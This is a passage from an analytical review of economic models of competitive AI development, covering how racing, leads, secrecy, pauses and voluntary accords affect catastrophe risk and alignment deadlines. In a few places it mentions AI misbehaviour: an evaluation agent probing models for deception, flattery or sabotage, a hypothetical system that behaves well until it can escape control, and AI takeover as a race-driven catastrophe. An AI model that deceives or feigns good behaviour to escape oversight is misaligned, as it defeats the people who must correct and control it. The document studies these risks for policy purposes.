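The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest for leadership depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule. If the laboratories first count all the hazard from their own research, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. Ignoring two thirds of the hazard triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. Gan reports an average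 of 65% over the two orders, but a policy that removed only one cause would have the full effect of removing it first.

The contest's importance is also partly an assumption. Gan chose the value of a head start so that racing laboratories would put 50% of their computing power into capability research, the share that gives an 18-month takeoff. If a month's delay really is worth 0.083, the exercise shows that discounting and shared danger can't explain such a fast race by themselves. It doesn't measure what a head start is worth to an actual company. If leadership made the winner only twice as rich as each loser, with everything else unchanged, the takeoff would last 29 months and the risk would be 49%.

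For some inputs no head-start value produces the assumed race:

- If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, the danger is packed into so few months that hurrying through it saves a good deal of exposure. With a 9-month takeoff, a laboratory whose rivals put 50% into research would do better either by nearly stopping or by going as fast as it could.
- If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and shared danger alone push laboratories past 50%. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10%. Gan argues that a figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such overall estimates.
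- The fit also fails if safety research during a pause helps much less than Gan assumes, or if nearly all the danger comes from having powerful systems in use.

If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 44% of the gap on average, so it is no longer the larger cause. I trust the direction of Gan's results more than the figure of 69 months, which requires laboratories to spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research. A rule that may delay the takeoff by at most a year reduces the risk only to 47%.

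### When speed comes out of the safety budget

In Gan's model, laboratories change the date but not their safety effort. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) instead varies safety effort and leaves out calendar time. Each of n teams has a random ability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI, which is safe with probability equal to that team's s.

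How much a team hates losing depends on its enmity, e. At e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins. If nobody knows anyone's ability, a team that cuts safety slightly gains s × e in the cases where the cut makes it win, and loses only in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in n. These balance when

**s = μ/(e × n)**

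or at complete safety if that expression exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. When everyone knows everyone's ability, the chances rise to 67% and 83%, because a leader who can see a close rival behind it cuts its safety margin. Reducing enmity to 0.5 makes two teams completely safe if they know nothing about ability, and lowers the chance of disaster to 42% if they know everything.

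The finding about information should worry anyone who wants laboratories to publish how capable their systems are. The finding assumes that teams learn who is ahead without acquiring each other's methods. Gan considers the opposite case, where every laboratory immediately publishes all its capability findings. No laboratory can then get ahead, and everyone's research advances the same frontier, so in the model the laboratories slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories would publish late and leave out some research, and foreign rivals could also read what they published.

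*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it comes. For alignment research, this means that competition both brings the deadline forward and takes people away from the work.

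They also find that above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. For example, suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm $100 million, and otherwise pays the winner $100 million. The expected value of winning is −$20 million, while that of staying out when another firm wins is −$60 million. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if a rival will build it anyway, each would rather win. In a summary by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to cut safety.

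Restricting resources does not always help, because although more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner in this model, they can also leave room for more safety work when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Gan's results also favor having fewer competitors. Two racing laboratories take 28 months with a 53% risk, whereas four take less than 15 months with an 81% risk.

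### Whether the market also pays for alignment

All these models assume that customers don't pay for safety. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new AI models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, flattery or sabotage, while a separate model scores the results. Misbehaviour scores fell substantially during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though he makes an exception of xAI.

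This is a fair objection to any model in which money spent on alignment is taken from the product, since companies don't want to sell an assistant that lies to its users. But falling scores in a competitive industry don't show that competition caused the fall, and customers can only reward the kinds of alignment they notice. A system that behaved well until it could escape control would still sell well before then. Rinehart himself acknowledges that the trend may not continue after the next large jump in capability.

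The incentive would also have to be strong. In the Lee and Wilde example, going from one laboratory to five multiplies the hazard of the deadline by 7.3. To keep alignment's chance at 62%, competition would have to speed up alignment research by the same factor, cutting its average time from 10 years to 1.4.

Evidence from science suggests that people who race also do worse work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) again uses the database of protein structures, which scores each structure on how well the model fits the experimental data. The paper predicts how many citations each structure would attract, using only what scientists could know beforehand. Compared with structures at the 10th percentile of predicted citations, those at the 90th were 60% more likely to be in a race, were finished more than two months faster, and scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

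To check whether quality falls with importance only because important proteins are harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at federally funded groups tasked with covering as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other teams. They had less reason to race, and the quality of their work fell less steeply with importance. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers told to expect strong competition said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks. Together, these results are fairly convincing evidence that racing causes some of the loss in quality.

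Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment, which typically costs $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Alignment researchers may not be able to run another experiment if a method fails on the system it was meant for.

### Whether danger moves the deadline

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that laboratories will slow down by themselves as the danger becomes clearer. Suppose winning is worth $100 million and losing is worth $20 million. Subtract an expected loss of $50 million from both, because a catastrophe would hit everyone. Winning is still better by $80 million, and it would be even if the expected loss were $500 million. Since the loss cancels out of the comparison, a larger danger doesn't postpone anyone's launch.

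The cancellation holds only if a laboratory can't reduce the danger by waiting. Laboratories in Gan's model can, and they take this into account, although each counts only a third of the benefit. When the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a month's delay lowers total hazard by only 0.017, so laboratories facing the same prize would have a reason to go faster than the 18-month pace.

Better alignment research can have the same effect. If safety research in Gan's model became twice as productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 32% at the old pace. But racing laboratories would respond by putting everything except the 5% for safety into capability research and would finish in under 15 months. The faster pace would cancel part of the improvement, leaving the risk at 44%. In the running example, doubling the alignment hazard raises the chance of meeting an 18-month deadline from 14% to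 26%, but the chance is 22% if the deadline shortens to 14.6 months in response.

A company that pauses on its own moves the deadline by less than the length of the pause, partly because its rivals may still arrive on time. Computing power also continues to grow during the pause, so in Gan's model a one-month pause at the start of the takeoff delays the company's own arrival by only about 11 days. A one-month pause just before the end delays it by nearly the full month and lowers the company's chance of leadership from 33.3% to 31.7%.

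Lasting restraint by one company achieves more, but still much less than a common rule. If one of Gan's three laboratories cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is just over a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Smaller steps by one laboratory have almost no effect on its rivals in Gan's model, and would make them speed up if the prize were smaller. According to the Harris School's summary, however, rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution.

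The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a recent case of companies responding to danger together. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

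Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as before. The accord could still make the race safer by increasing safety work. If it raised safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% at every laboratory, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories would also put more into capability research. Under a common rule on speed, the risk with the same safety share would be 4.1%.

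This prediction follows from the model's assumption that audits affect only safety research. In practice, an auditor might find a problem that takes months to fix, and a board committee might refuse to release the AI system until then. The accord would then delay that company's release even though it has no terms on speed. Whether it also delayed the deadline for everyone would depend on whether the other five companies' auditors were equally strict, and the companies don't have to publish what their auditors find. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could help, but Gan notes that even this may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement between competitors on development speed would probably raise more.

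## Leads, head starts and catching up

A leading laboratory can burn its lead, in Carlsmith's phrase, by pausing to work on alignment. How much this achieves depends on how long the lead is and what rivals do when they see it. Memoryless models can't be used to study either factor, because nobody in them is ever ahead. In models where past research counts, a lead can make rivals quit, ease off or work harder, depending on the model's details.

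### How a month's head start can end a race

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of $100 million. Research costs each firm $8 million a year, and a firm's hazard rises in proportion to the time it has spent on the problem. A firm working alone would take 10 years on average. If we ignore interest, it can expect to earn $20 million. If two firms start together and neither quits, each wins half the time and the race lasts 7.1 years on average, so each can expect to lose $6.6 million.

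If one firm starts a month before the other and neither quits, the leader wins only about 50.5% of the time. But both firms' prospects improve as they gain experience, and the leader's improve first. About 9.6 months after the follower starts, the leader reaches the point where it can expect a profit from then on even if its rival never quits. The follower doesn't reach that point until 11.1 months. So at 9.6 months the leader is certain to stay, and the follower must quit because it can expect only losses.

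Both firms can work this out in advance. At nine months, the leader knows its rival will soon leave, so it has no reason to leave itself, and the follower would be paying for research it is about to abandon. The same reasoning applies at eight months, at seven, and so on back to the beginning, so the follower never starts.

Fudenberg and colleagues proved that a head start of any length has this effect if a lone firm expects a profit, two firms that never quit expect losses, and the follower cannot overtake the leader in experience. In the example, if research cost $5 million a year instead of $8 million, each firm would expect to make about $15 million even against a rival that never quit, so a head start would not deter the follower.

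The condition about losses probably fails for AI, since a company that comes second can still earn a great deal. The result also doesn't help a leader that wants to stop for alignment work, because the leader deters its rival only by continuing its own research, and a one-month pause uses up a one-month lead. The leader could safely take its time only once the rival had left for good. The model assumes that any firm that stops never returns, but an AI laboratory that gives up on a frontier model can come back a year later.

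### How a follower stays in the race

A follower keeps competing if it has some chance of leapfrogging, which means becoming the favourite itself. In the two-stage race that Fudenberg and colleagues studied, for example, a firm with less experience can leapfrog if it is lucky enough to complete the preliminary invention first. The former leader may then drop out. Two firms may therefore compete hard over the first stage even if the whole race is too expensive for both to finish.

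The other way is to catch up before the leader notices. In each period of their third model, each firm takes zero, one or two steps and sees its rival's choice only afterwards. Two steps in one period cost more than twice as much as one. A firm that is two or more steps behind quits, and firms that are level both go at full speed.

If the gap is a single step, both firms randomize their choices. Suppose the prize is $100 million, one step costs $8 million and a double step costs $20 million. The leader needs one more step and its rival needs two. If the leader always took the single step, the rival would take two and tie, but if it always took two, the rival would quit and the leader would be wasting money. In equilibrium, the leader takes the single step 40% of the time and the rival quits 76% of the time.

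Halving the time it takes to see a rival's progress halves the largest lead at which a follower still competes. If firms could watch each other continuously, any lead would again end the race. Secrecy therefore helps a follower who is close behind stay in the race.

### Whether the leader or the follower works harder

Firms that stay in a race still have to decide how hard to work. In *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) calculated how much effort two firms would make when each has up to three steps to complete and more effort shortens the expected time for each step. The table gives effort as a percentage of what each firm puts in when both have one step left. The chances of winning follow from the effort levels he calculated.

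| Steps left: leader, follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 57 | 38 | 80% |
| 1, 3 | 25 | 10 | 94% |
| 2, 2 | 54 | 54 | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 46 | 29 | 77% |
| 3, 3 | 45 | 45 | 50% |

The leader always works harder than the follower, so a small lead tends to grow. Doraszelski lists a 1987 paper by Harris and Vickers among several staged models with this pattern. But both firms ease off when the gap widens. A leader with one step left works a quarter as hard when its rival has three steps left as when its rival also has one, so it takes four times as long on average to finish. If the last step were a dangerous AI system, a clear lead would postpone the deadline. The effect is this large partly because Vickers assumes that firms don't mind waiting for their money, so a firm without close rivals has no reason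 to hurry.

In Doraszelski's model, where a firm's hazard depends on both its current effort and its stock of knowledge, the follower generally works harder than the leader. With constant returns to knowledge, this was true for every parameter combination he could solve reliably. With increasing returns, the follower may work less than the leader at first but works harder once it has learned enough.

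The two models differ in what the follower's next success is worth. In Vickers's race, if the follower has two steps left and the leader has one, completing a step only brings the follower level, and an expensive final round begins. In Doraszelski's, either firm can make the discovery at any moment, even the one that is behind. The leader's knowledge also keeps giving it a chance of discovery whether or not it spends more, so it can ease off and still usually wins. In one of his simulations, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge that firms eventually settle at, and the follower starts with none. The follower narrows the gap throughout, yet the leader wins 72% of the time.

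The industry studies that Doraszelski cites suggest that firms try to catch up when they fall behind, though he calls the evidence sparse. Lerner found in 1997 that disk drive makers were more likely to innovate if they trailed the industry leader, and Khanna found in 1995 that makers of high-end computers tried to catch up when they fell behind the technological frontier. Doraszelski's own example is the race to sequence the human genome, which Celera Genomics entered as the underdog in 1998. The Human Genome Project responded by moving its target date from 2005 to 2003, and Celera completed a draft in 2000. These examples don't prove that followers try harder, since copying an advance may be easier than making a new one.

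AI research may also be changing in a way that favours leaders. In Doraszelski's model, past knowledge and current effort are added together. He suggests that if they were multiplied instead, so that knowledge helped only a firm that was still working, the leader would have more reason to keep up its effort. Laboratories that use their best models to develop the next ones are in a similar position.

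### What a seven-week lead buys

So far, leads in AI have been short. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the top position changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Followers working harder could explain these frequent changes, but so could several nearly level laboratories releasing their models at different times.

Seven weeks is only a rough guide to how long a leader could pause. A company's real lead is longer if it has a stronger model in-house than the one it has released. If it kept first place by releasing an improved model during that time, it would have lost the position sooner by pausing.

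Suppose a laboratory is seven weeks ahead of its nearest rival and stops just before building the system that sets the deadline. If the rival carries on, the deadline moves back by seven weeks. In the running example, with 5 years to the original deadline, this delay adds the following to the chance of success.

| Research process | Seven weeks at present effort | Seven weeks at five times present effort |
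|---|---|---|
| 1 stage (memoryless) | 0.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 4 stages | 1.0 points | 5.1 points |
| 10 stages | 0.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Fixed requirement | none | none |

The right-hand column is based on two generous assumptions: that the laboratory moves enough people and computing power into alignment to multiply the whole field's effort by five, and that the newcomers are as useful as experienced alignment researchers from their first day.

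These gains are averages over everything that might have happened by the deadline. A laboratory deciding whether to use up its lead would have a better idea of how much of the research remained. In the four-stage case at present effort, seven weeks would give a 5.2% chance of finishing if only the last stage remained, and a 0.14% chance if two stages remained. A short lead therefore helps most when the field is nearly finished, for instance when it has a method and needs a few more weeks to test it.

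The solution must also reach the rival. If the leader finds it in the sixth week and the rival builds its system in the seventh without using it, the pause has made only the leader's system safe.

### Would a leader choose to stop?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Two firms each choose a speed, from a complete stop to a maximum, and can change it at any time. Safety advances steadily at less than the maximum speed, whatever the firms do. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If they pause, the danger continues until safety catches up.

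A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Suppose profits grow by 5% a year if both firms race, and by 2.5% if both advance only as fast as safety does. Slowing down lowers each firm's profit growth by 2.5 points, so both are better off if they slow down together when racing would bring a constant hazard of more than 2.5% a year. But a firm that pulls ahead alone also takes profit from its rival, so the hazard may have to be higher for restraint to last.

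In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether firms race depends on how high the hazard is. If it is low, firms that start level can't sustain permanent joint restraint. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm would rather hold back even if the other raced. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety makes restraint more likely, but it doesn't eliminate the racing equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

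In the equilibrium with restraint, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then stops and waits until either safety or its rival has caught up. The follower keeps racing throughout, which adds no danger because only the most capable system counts towards the hazard. So a leader that cares only about profit may pause, although it may first take some risk to get further ahead. Since safety advances at a fixed rate in this model, the leader can't use the pause to speed up alignment research, though it might in practice.

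A lead doesn't always make people more careful. Emery, Park and Trager cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war.

### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

The firms in that model watch each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which a new capability stays secret for a fixed time, until the firm deploys it. A firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking an informal truce more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that openness about internal capabilities makes restraint easier to sustain.

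Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that publishing capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but in their model the team with the slightest advantage always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, also allows for luck. In its model, teams that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead, while teams that learn they are far apart compete less. On balance, publishing makes the race safer unless a small advantage nearly guarantees victory.

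A seven-week lead that keeps changing hands doesn't look decisive, which favours openness for now. That could change if AI speeds up its own development so much that a few weeks' lead becomes permanent. Emery and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous if the losers' systems can cause a disaster too. Losers tend to be the teams that take the fewest precautions, and each team is tempted to rely on the others' caution.

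*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies a firm that can keep a better development method secret while it is still working on the product. Suppose that, on average, the existing method takes 10 years, while the better one takes 4 years to discover and 4 more to apply. Firm A discovers it while firm B is still searching. If B learns of the discovery, it should stop searching and use the old method, which gives it a 29% chance of winning instead of 25%. By keeping the discovery secret, A raises its own chance from 71% to 75%.

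A could instead patent the method and sell B a licence. Both firms would then finish sooner and spend less on research, and A could charge for the benefit. If research costs each firm $1 million a year, the two choices are worth the following to A.

| Prize | Patent and license | Keep it secret |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $20.3 million | $19.5 million |
| $100 million | $70.3 million | $72.0 million |

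The saving in research costs is the same however large the prize is, but a few extra points of winning chance are worth more when the prize is bigger. This simplified version assumes that B never suspects anything, whereas in the full model B may move part of its effort to the old method after a long silence. Kim and Poggi still find that very high stakes lead firms to hide breakthroughs, which slows innovation. This result holds if the law is likely to let a firm go on using a secret method after a rival patents it. If that protection is weak, firms disclose.

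AI laboratories that expect an enormous prize have the most reason to hide a method that improves both alignment and capability. Such secrecy can hurt alignment research, because teams that hide completed stages from each other are much less likely to meet a deadline than teams that share them.

### Racing in order to be ahead

Taking the lead does not by itself give alignment research more time. Some people argue that a laboratory or country that cares about safety should race, because only the leader can decide to slow down at the critical moment. But suppose a careless rival will build a dangerous system in five years. A careful laboratory could hurry, build its own in four and a half years, and then spend six months on alignment before using it. The rival still builds its system after five years, so alignment research has as long as it would have had if the careful laboratory had not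 hurried.

The careful laboratory gains six months to study and work with a more capable model, and perhaps some influence over regulators and customers, but a dangerous system also exists six months earlier. The laboratory gains calendar time only if its lead makes the rival slow down or quit.

Suppose the careful laboratory waits two extra years if its rival gives up, and otherwise the rival speeds up and finishes six months early. In the memoryless case, the chance that alignment meets the deadline rises from 39% to 50% if the rival quits and falls to 36% if it speeds up. Racing then helps only if the rival has more than a 22% chance of quitting. With four stages, the threshold is 17%. Evidence from computers and disk drives that followers try to catch up is a reason to doubt that a lead would make rivals quit that often.

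Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the argument mainly as it applies to countries. Those who want the United States to race believe that AGI would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They fear that an authoritarian state would use it to make its rule permanent. In 2024, a commission advising Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also counted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Amodei among the advocates of racing, though by September 2026 both supported slowing frontier AI development.

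A race for a decisive advantage resembles a model that Vickers calls a tug-of-war, in which the prize goes to the first player to get a certain number of stages ahead. He thought few economic contests were like this. If winning requires a lead of three stages, a player one stage ahead already has an 81% chance of winning, because the player behind cuts its effort more sharply. An early lead helps a lot in such a contest, but the leader has to increase it to win, and can't give it up to work on safety.

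Advocates of racing see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better for each country whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

They reply that these payoffs leave out most of the danger. Racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including an AI takeover, a preventive war by a country afraid of losing, and a breakdown of institutions that can't adapt quickly enough. The winner would suffer from these too. Suppose that if either country races, the added danger lowers each country's payoff by 3 points. A country that races alone now gets 1 point instead of 4, so if its rival holds back, it does better to hold back too and get 3. If its rival races, it still does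 better to race, because it gets −1 instead of −3. With these numbers, a country should race only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race.

This is like the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where either outcome can last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They also doubt that arriving first would allow one country to dominate the rest. Each country also affects what the other expects. Offers of cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, make the other side less likely to race, while racing to secure a lead makes it more likely to race too.
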